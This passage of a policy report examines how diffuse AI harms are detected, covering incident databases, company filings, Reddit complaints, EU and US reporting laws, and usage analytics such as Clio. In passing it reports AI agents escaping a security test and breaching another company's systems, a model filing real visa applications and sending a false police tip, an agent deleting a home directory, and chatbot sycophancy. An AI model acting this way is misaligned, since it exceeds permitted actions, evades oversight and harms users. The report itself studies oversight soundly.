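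The test was somewhat unfair to the database, partly because the two records cover different things. The database includes Tesla cars under human supervision and some crashes outside California, while the state's record covers neither. Random variation in small monthly counts also lowers the correlation. If California averaged nine collisions a month with a standard deviation of five, and journalists picked one collision in fifteen completely at random, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The actual figure is well below that, so small numbers alone probably don't explain it, but it was never reasonable to expect a figure near 1. News coverage may also track severe crashes better than minor ones, which this test did not examine.

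Even so, the result is discouraging, because driverless car crashes are among the AI harms most likely to make the news. If monthly news counts can't track crashes, they are unlikely to track a slow change in the quality of chatbot advice.

Abraham and colleagues reply that human experts can still use the data. As a demonstration, they excluded the Tesla cases, focused on California and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. They then searched the reports for signs of changes in deployment and picked out the February 2016 incident that was Waymo's first on record, a June 2022 incident that showed its rival Cruise had arrived, and the October 2023 accident that led Cruise to leave the market. Two of these events, they say, matched the changes in risk that mattered most for policy.

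This is only weak support for expert panels. No independent panel took part, and the researchers already had the state's data when they chose the events. Their assumption about safety also removes the hardest question, which is whether each mile is becoming more or less dangerous. They concede that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk, and that driverless cars have not clearly reached the later phases. A better test would give outside experts the news reports alone, record their phase for each period and only then show them the state's figures. Success would still say little about diffuse harms, because a new taxi company's first crash makes the news and a chatbot's first slightly bad answer does not. (Abraham and colleagues also tried the method on deepfakes, but no mandatory record exists to check that result.)

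### Company filings do not fill the gap

Companies might disclose to investors what the press overlooks or soon stops covering. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested the narrower question of whether a company's filings with the US securities regulator mention the incidents that the AI Incident Database links to it. They matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States, and searched each company's annual, quarterly and major-event reports for the following 12 months.

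| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The total of seven for the first two rows is an upper bound, because a second researcher disagreed with all three classifications in the second row. The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. To check for missed disclosures, Chincholikar and Chawla read the full filings for 40 of the 300 incidents in the last two rows. They found none, but by the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

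Disclosure seems to have depended on money and lawsuits. The property company Zillow reported a charge of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy houses, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI, led to a substantive disclosure. One would expect many small harms in these categories.

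None of this shows that the companies broke the law. Securities rules require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a $50 loss to each of a few thousand people may not qualify. The study also starts from incidents already in the database, so it can't show what companies know about harms that journalists missed. It does show that investors and regulators could not use these documents to rebuild the public record, let alone add to it.

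### Sorting complaints on Reddit

People who would never contact a journalist may still complain online. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, built a method for finding such complaints on the discussion site Reddit. The method has three main steps, each using a Gemini language model.

The model first filtered posts for AI harm, using instructions the researchers developed by labelling a few hundred posts by hand. The researchers used it to find the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm, then collected 5.7 million posts from these communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026. The model marked about 575,000 of them as describing harm from AI or serious worry about it. For each of these, it then recorded details such as who had suffered the harm and how severe the author seemed to think it was, and wrote a short summary.

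The third step was to build the categories from the posts instead of taking them from experts. The model extracted 1.6 million short descriptions of problems, merged them into 43,000, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. It then assigned every post to one or more of these.

The researchers checked the filter on 100 posts, half of which it had accepted and half rejected. They report that 70 percent of the accepted posts were correct and that the filter caught 97 percent of the true cases in this sample. The 97 percent figure is too high for the full set of posts. It implies one missed case among the 50 rejected posts, but the filter rejected about 5.1 million posts. At that rate, it missed about 100,000 true cases and caught roughly 80 percent, though a single miss is too little evidence to be confident of either number. About 170,000 of the accepted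 posts may not describe AI harm, although the researchers expected later sorting to remove some of these.

The largest category was user frustration, which applied to 45 percent of posts and included many routine complaints about products. Factual errors and other inaccuracies accounted for 16 percent, and psychological distress for 14 percent. About 8,500 posts described grief after a company withdrew or changed an AI companion, a harm that the researchers found in none of the expert lists they reviewed. Other posts described AI agents that took actions their users had not approved, including one that deleted a user's entire home directory. Posts about such agents rose steeply in early 2026, while complaints about employers adopting AI too early grew steadily.

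The method's main advantage is speed. Posts about grief surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. The surges were visible within days, whereas researchers can take months or years to revise an expert list. But Rowe and colleagues found the surges in past data, when the dates of the model changes were already known. Harm from an abrupt product change is also the easiest kind to see in a weekly chart. Nobody has yet shown that the method can give early warning of harm that builds up slowly and has no known starting date.

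The researchers chose their 1,000 communities by how much each discussed AI harm in May and June 2026, at the end of the period. This favours communities where the subject had recently become popular, so it probably exaggerates the rise in complaints over the previous 18 months. The number of posts also can't be turned into a harm rate, because nobody knows how many AI users read or post in these communities.

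Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70 percent of the posts concerned harm to the person who wrote them, and the method largely missed societal harms. Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with 24 types of risk in an expert list from MIT. The categories covered 13 types fully and 8 partly, and omitted three, including the concentration of power.

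Social media therefore removes the need to interest a journalist, but it doesn't remove the need to notice the harm.

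## Why legal reporting duties rarely reach diffuse harm

Governments can require companies to report harm, so that discovering it doesn't depend on journalists or Reddit complaints. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws for AI. But most of these reporting duties are triggered by a serious event, and a diffuse harm may never produce one.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

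- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, they have at most 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries.

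*Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models. They must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds:

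- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, with the same result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses California's definition and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. A separate California law, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

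| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | No practical effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days or 24 hours | In force since January 2026 |
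| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Begins in January 2027 |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly | Law in force, first report due in July 2027 |

Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Commission slides in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explain that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on the label have no practical effect until then. The slides used a different article as their example, but the same reasoning covers Article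 73.

Article 72 is better suited to detecting diffuse harm because it requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. But its purpose is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and providers do not have to send the results to a regulator routinely. It also depends on the high-risk classification, which has been postponed.

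### One chatbot and 100,000 users

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has 10 million users and slightly worsens distress in 100,000 of them. They sleep worse and feel lower, but all keep working and none goes to hospital.

Article 73 would probably not apply even after 2027, because general conversation is not on the list of high-risk uses. Even if the company sold the chatbot for a listed use, the harm would have to be serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a psychological disease as serious when it keeps someone from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. None of the 100,000 people meets that test. A footnote in the draft says that seriousness should generally take account of a harm's scale and scope, so a lawyer could argue that 100,000 mild cases are serious together. This would be difficult to argue because the Act mentions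 only a person's health, whereas the OECD's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to the health of "a person or groups of people".

The draft guidance also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. If a company designs its chatbot to be agreeable and that agreeableness harms people, there has arguably been no such deviation.

The Code of Practice is broader under Article 55. It states that harm to health can be mental, and companies are expected to look for incidents in social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Companies must also report patterns from their monitoring, including aggregate data on near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident that the pattern seems connected to. The 100,000 mild cases include no serious incident, so they would not trigger this duty.

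SB 53 and the RAISE Act are even further from covering this case. As Gomez and colleagues point out, California counts a single incident as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys property worth over $1 billion, so the chatbot's harm would not qualify. SB 243 would apply only if the product counted as a companion chatbot, and even then, few of the 100,000 users would say anything that triggered a crisis referral.

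A company could know from a good study that its product had made 100 people seriously ill and still have no case that it clearly had to report. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 people in the example would have become seriously depressed in a given year anyway, and the chatbot adds another 100. Those 100 cases are clearly serious, but if nothing distinguishes them from the other 1,000, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular case is 100 in 1,100, or about 9 percent. Under the draft guidance, an incident is causal if the harm would not otherwise have occurred, though a muddled addition suggests that a reasonable likelihood or a balance of probabilities may be enough. On a balance of probabilities, the chatbot would have to double the rate of depression before any case became reportable. The Act's standard, a "reasonable likelihood", could be lower, but 9 percent is a weak basis for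 reporting any individual case.

Reporting deadlines under EU law also run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident, and a company that never studies its users' distress is unlikely to become aware of one.

European law does cover one kind of diffuse harm, at least on paper. The draft guidance's examples of reportable breaches of fundamental rights include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Such patterns may be visible only across many decisions. The draft requires these breaches to be reported only when they occur on a large scale, which is the reverse of how it treats health. This is probably because discrimination is illegal even when each victim loses little, whereas no law forbids slightly lowering someone's mood.

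High thresholds can exclude dramatic events too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the think tank GovAI, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, although OpenAI did notify the EU. GovAI recommends that governments extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during testing, require independent investigations, and try out legal protection for companies that report early. These changes would cover a case like Hugging Face, but not the chatbot, because it has neither caused an incident nor narrowly avoided one.

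### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues, who ran the Grok deepfakes through a set of escalation rules, wanted to know more generally whether such rules catch what they are supposed to catch. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident deserves international attention, and applied them in order:

1. *Causation*: was AI a cause?
2. *Scope*: does an existing exclusion apply, such as for military use?
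3. *Immediate escalation*: did the AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did somebody take the model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. *Pattern*: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they should be judged together?
5. *Harm*: what kind of harm was it, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. *Spread*: does containing it require several countries?
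7. *Irreversibility*: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. *Near miss*: did it expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The third criterion does not require proof of harm. It follows the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hacking with AI help; Grok deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted for AI models to learn from |
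| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

From these cases and the legal texts, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead authorities to miss incidents. First, laws often require confirmed harm even when the developer can see only the risk. Second, they assess incidents one at a time. Third, they set thresholds too vague for companies to test in practice, such as "serious harm to a person's health". California's threshold of 50 casualties is easy to test but excludes real, moderate harm. Fourth, they are written for discrete events, which ongoing conditions never produce. A continuous, worldwide harm meets a rule about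 cross-border spread every day, so an authority can either treat the alarm as permanent, which makes it useless, or ignore it.

The two diffuse cases in the test, deepfakes and psychological harm, reached the top outcome only because the fourth criterion allowed the researchers to judge many small harms together. This result is less certain than the table suggests, because neither case reached level 4 in any single category when Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add these scores up. The escalation must therefore have rested partly on the researchers' judgement that the harm was severe, and a stricter assessor could have stopped both cases at the fifth criterion.

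The test is also limited because the researchers both chose the ten incidents and wrote the rules, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They tested the incidents against their own criteria, so their criticism of European and Californian law depends mainly on reading the legal texts. That criticism is still persuasive, because anyone can check the wording and the chatbot example supports the same conclusion.

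### Grouping cases that share a cause

Financial regulation already has a rule for adding up small incidents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer failures. Its thresholds include:

- more than 10 percent of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- an impact in two or more EU countries
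- a cost of more than €100,000

A failure that affects a critical service is generally major if it crosses two of the thresholds. Smaller failures count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, appear to share a root cause, and meet this test together. Suppose a bug in a large bank's payment app locks out 30,000 customers for an hour and costs €30,000, which is below every threshold. If the bug returns three more times within six months and affects different customers each time, the total is 120,000 customers and €120,000, and the bank must report the four failures as one major incident.

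The Code of Practice for general-purpose models also mentions similar incidents, but its rule lets a company put several serious incidents into one report. Each incident must already be serious, so the rule reduces paperwork without requiring companies to report any additional incidents.

A DORA-style rule would suit harms that consist of many similar incidents. The Grok images were countable files that all came from one product feature. The rule would do less for the 100,000 distressed users, because a company can group only the cases it has logged, and it has logged none of these. Choosing a root cause is also harder for an AI company than for a bank. A single faulty update is a clear cause, but "the chatbot agrees too much" could cover nearly every complaint about a product. Gomez and colleagues propose three types of root cause (technical, related to a model's capabilities, or contextual),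 each with its own time window, and they concede that matching cases across companies would be difficult.

### Watching a rate instead of waiting for an event

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, which means tracking a harm rate continuously and acting when it leaves an agreed range. They base this on how banks handle fraud. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month, because stopping all of it would mean refusing many honest payments. It might decide in advance that losses of 5 to 7 cents per €100 are normal and that a rate of 8 cents, rather than any single theft, calls for an investigation.

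To apply this to AI, companies and regulators would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on worrying conversations, but their categories only partly overlap. Banks likewise could compare their losses only after international rules gave them common categories. Companies would then need to measure the rate continuously rather than publish occasional snapshots. Finally, someone would have to set tolerances for a sudden jump above the baseline, a smaller rise that lasts, or the absolute level of a particular harm.

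Both kinds of rise matter, as the chatbot example shows. Suppose 2.0 percent of the 10 million users normally show signs of marked distress in a given month, and the company checks a random 50,000 of them each month. Chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 0.06 percentage points, so an alarm set at 2.2 percent would almost never go off by accident. If the chatbot then slightly worsens distress in 100,000 people, and one in ten of them starts to show signs of marked distress, the true rate rises to 2.1 percent and the alarm does not go off. But after six months the company has checked 300,000 users, and the rise is about four times what chance would typically produce, so a rule about sustained increases would catch it.

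That works only if the chatbot was harmless when measurement began. If it had been making people worse since its launch, the baseline would already be 2.1 percent and the measurements would show no change. Gomez and colleagues argue that the useful trigger is an abnormal change in harm, rather than its presence. This is reasonable for a bank, but for a new technology it risks treating whatever harm came first as normal. A baseline updated every year can also creep upwards. With a tolerance of 10 percent a year, a harm that grew by 8 percent a year would double in nine years without triggering an alarm.

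Regulators could reduce the problem by taking the baseline from another group, such as comparable people who don't use the product, or users who still have the previous version. They could also set a ceiling that applies even when the rate is steady, though that means deciding how much harm is acceptable. Gomez and Machado say in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that somebody still has to define acceptable baselines for standing harms. Until somebody does, each developer will in effect set its own baseline.

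The comparison with fraud is weakest on incentives. A bank usually bears much of its fraud losses and records them in its accounts, so it wants the baseline to be low. An AI company doesn't lose money when its users are distressed, and its accounts don't record their distress. It also controls the software that detects distress, so it could lower the reported rate by making the detector less sensitive. Tolerance-based monitoring is still the only approach in this section that fits a harm with no events, but it would need an outside body to check the measurements and set the limits.

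### What a yearly count can add

California's SB 243 is a modest step in this direction. From July 2027, companies that operate companion chatbots in the state must tell its Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. Nobody has to decide whether a case was serious or whether the chatbot caused it, and a company must file even if nothing newsworthy happened. After a few years, the state will have a series of yearly counts, which incident reports can't provide.

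The numbers will be hard to interpret because the law requires a count of referrals but not the number of users. A rise could come from more users, a better detector or more danger. Since a referral is the company's response, a fall could mean that users are doing better or that the company has stopped noticing the ones who need help. The state could fix much of this by also requiring the number of users and the detector's tested accuracy. Reporting is also slow, so an increase that began in January 2027 would first appear in the report due in July 2028, 18 months later.

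Periodic counts can reveal a trend that a single event report can't, but an event report is still needed to reconstruct what the system did in a particular incident and why.

### The case for collecting much more

Another answer is to let many more people report a much wider range of events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends a government-run system for *adverse event reporting*, like those for vaccines and aircraft. It suggests requiring developers to report and letting users do so voluntarily.

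Bommasani and colleagues mainly argue that regulators don't have to list every harm in advance. If companies must report unwanted or damaging outcomes, their reports can include harms that nobody predicted. Companies might also fix shared weaknesses before these become expensive, and agencies could pass reports to whoever has the authority to act. They consider the burden limited, because a company has to report only when something happens and the government doesn't have to monitor every product.

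They acknowledge the difficulties. They cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents in the United States will cost billions of dollars over ten years. Some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests that compliance can be low even when the law requires reports. And systems with overly broad criteria have sometimes collected so many irrelevant reports that the useful ones were hard to find. They therefore advise the state to begin with a narrow set of tightly defined harms and widen it after reviewing the results. The European Commission defends its seriousness filter on similar grounds, saying that without it authorities would receive a stream of reports that call for no action.

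The expense of reading reports may be a weaker objection than it looks. If all 100,000 users in the example filed a report and an official spent ten minutes on each, the work would take ten people about a year, and software could do much of the sorting. It would be harder to prove from the reports that the chatbot caused harm. Most users would report that they felt worse while using it, which is also true of many people whom it didn't harm.

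Starting with narrow criteria makes sense for mandatory reports, because companies could be penalised for misinterpreting vague ones. A form for voluntary user reports should be broad from the start, because narrow criteria would exclude the mild and unfamiliar complaints that might reveal a diffuse harm. Even a broad form would capture only what users notice, and Bommasani and colleagues say that such a system should complement randomised trials and large studies.

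### The federal plans of October 2026

In October 2026 the US federal government also took two steps towards incident reporting, described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Soon afterwards, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate advanced AI agents.

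The voluntary practices focus on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Near misses count, as do incidents that affect nobody outside the company. Hoefer gives the example of a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months.

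This is broader than SB 53, which requires actual harm except when a model deceives its developer, but it still covers discrete events at the companies that build the most advanced systems. A chatbot that gives users the sympathetic answers they asked for would not count as a loss of control. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes extending New York's system to the whole supply chain, because the developer of an openly available model often can't see what happens when others use it. That would include more of the organisations that deal directly with users, but they would still be reporting incidents.

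A company can take months to notice even a discrete event. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip had an exact date, a recipient and a written record, but by Hoefer's account the company detected it only in late September.

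## What AI companies can see in their usage data

A company that runs a chatbot has the conversations in which any harm from the chatbot would appear, including those that no user would report. But nobody can read millions of conversations, and most users would not want anyone to. Companies therefore use AI models to search the records, and the results depend on what the models look for and how often they are wrong.

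### How Clio finds a pattern

Anthropic built the best-documented tool of this kind, Clio, to study conversations with its chatbot Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process that goes roughly as follows:

1. *Extract features.* A model reads each conversation and records its topic, language and length, leaving out private details.
2. *Cluster.* Software converts each topic description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.
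3. *Apply privacy thresholds.* Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. *Summarise.* A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. *Audit.* Another model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.
6. *Review.* Analysts browse the remaining groups on a map or in a hierarchy, and can look at their size, their growth or how worrying the conversations seem.

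Grouping can expose a pattern that no single conversation reveals. Clio once turned up many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was within the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and banned them. (For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic switches off the thresholds and the audit, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts.)

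Diffuse harm is harder to find this way because the conversations involved may not resemble one another. If a chatbot flatters people about their careers, poems and divorces, a tool that groups conversations by topic will spread the flattery across many groups. Analysts can group conversations by another feature, such as how the chatbot responded, but they have to think of that feature first.

Rare patterns also fall below the thresholds. Suppose a pattern appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and Clio discards groups smaller than 50. A run on 100,000 conversations would contain about ten cases, and Clio would discard them. Analysts would need at least 500,000 conversations, and Clio would have to put every case in the same group. Companies could afford the larger run, since a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

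In tests that year, Clio put 94 percent of 19,476 synthetic conversations in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. The tests used the models of the time and measured how well Clio recognised topics, which are easier to recognise than harm. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, let some outside researchers use it, and combined it with classifiers that count behaviours chosen in advance. Counting works better than grouping for rare patterns because the cases don't have to form a group.

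### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made such a count in *Who's in Charge?* for harms like the one in the example of the chatbot and the quarrel. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

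A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would push a person in one of these directions. It comes in three kinds:

- *Reality distortion*: the chatbot could distort what the user believes, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets the chatbot decide who is right, wrong or a bad person.
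- *Action distortion*: the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages that the chatbot wrote word for word.

Each kind has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild reality distortion, while confirming a delusion is severe.

Sharma and colleagues sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. The researchers then converted their main rates into daily numbers by assuming a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. The last two daily numbers in this table come from applying the same assumption to their other results.

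| Finding | Share of conversations | Conversations per day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 | 300,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer than for reality distortion, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The daily numbers are counts of conversations rather than people, and they depend on Claude's rates holding for a much larger service with different users.

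The rates vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations, the rate was below 1 percent. A company could therefore lower its overall rate just by attracting more programmers.

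Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so to look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

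The rise may still reflect a change in who gives ratings more than a change in Claude. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 20 involve disempowerment and 500 are complaints about wrong answers. If a better model halves the complaints, the share involving disempowerment rises from 2 percent to 2.7 percent, even though there are still only 20 such conversations. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that users may have become more willing to disclose that they were vulnerable. Keeping a small, well-protected sample of ordinary conversations for longer would have given them a better baseline.

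For all three kinds, users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They also liked conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not those in which they had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction would therefore miss much of this harm and could mistake it for good service.

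The severity ratings are less certain than they look. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones, which matter most here. The initial filter also missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations.

### OpenAI's three figures

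OpenAI counts users rather than conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave three separate estimates, including the 0.07 percent for psychosis or mania. The right-hand column shows how many people each estimate implies among the company's 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
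| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure for suicide covers more than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them twice.

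Others soon blurred these distinctions. HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07 percent. Futurism reported that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicide, but 0.15 percent of 800 million is 1.2 million. Adding the suicide and attachment rows gives 2.4 million, which may be how the mistake arose. Such errors spread, because researchers such as Mengesha and colleagues base wider estimates on OpenAI's figures.

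A weekly figure alone also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people every week. OpenAI could probably narrow this range by checking how many accounts reappear.

### Small errors and rare events

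Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the other users. For every million users, it would flag 630 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only 39 percent of its flags would be right. A company that counted the flags would measure a rate of 0.16 percent, more than double the true 0.07 percent.

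In general, if the true rate is *p*, the detector catches a share *s* of real cases, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can work backwards to the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

The next table does this for a measured rate of 0.07 percent, with invented error rates.

| Real cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | True rate | Users per week among 800 million |
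|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 0.078% | 620,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.022% | 180,000 |
| 50% | None | 0.14% | 1.1 million |

OpenAI did not publish either error rate or say whether it had corrected for them. It warned that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that some content it should have blocked had got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

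Wrong flags are fairly easy to measure. By reading a random sample of 1,000 flagged cases, reviewers can estimate the share that were flagged correctly to within about three percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to measure. In the first example, the detector misses 70 people among the roughly 998,000 it does not flag, or about 1 in 14,000. Reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 43,000 unflagged users to expect to find three of them.

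A company can reduce wrong flags by checking in stages. Sharma and colleagues, for example, looked for signs of actual harm only in conversations already rated moderate or severe. They think their rates of actual harm are probably too low, since most people never return to a chatbot to express regret. This is plausible, but a rate as low as 0.048 percent could also be too high, because the whole process would only have to wrongly flag about 1 conversation in 2,000 to produce it.

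Changes to a detector can also create a trend or hide one. If the share of people wrongly flagged rose from 0.05 to 0.06 percent, about 80,000 more ChatGPT users would appear to be in distress each week. OpenAI says its future figures may not be directly comparable with its past ones. Anyone monitoring a harm rate against an agreed limit should therefore run the old and new detectors side by side for a while.

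### What the records leave out

Even a perfect detector could only analyze the conversation, not what the user did afterwards. Two people can receive the same bad advice, and one may ignore it while the other acts on it and ends a marriage. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own data, which can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom users would otherwise have asked. The company suggests interviewing users afterwards, and outside evidence such as clinical records can also help.

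Companies can also learn about outcomes by running an experiment alongside the analysis. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, paired a study of ChatGPT's usage with the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. Adding a randomised trial to usage data can show how a behaviour affects people as well as how common it is.

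In Anthropic's guidance study, about 6 percent of conversations sampled from March and April 2026 asked what the user should do in their personal life. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back against Claude's answers and 9 percent when they didn't.

Anthropic used these findings to create training examples for its next models. In a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. The models also differed in many other ways, so the new examples may not account for all of the improvement. Still, this is a rare case of a company finding a diffuse problem in its own records and trying to fix it without waiting for an incident.

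These figures are hard to compare with those of other companies. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that "practical advice" made up 28.1 percent of ChatGPT requests in OpenAI's published data. An internal OpenAI document put "life advice" at about 15 percent of conversations. Anthropic's figure is 6 percent, but the categories are too different to show whether people rely on ChatGPT for guidance far more than on Claude. A question about how to fix a tap, for example, may count as practical advice but is hardly personal guidance. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions for rating conversations, so other companies could apply the same definitions.

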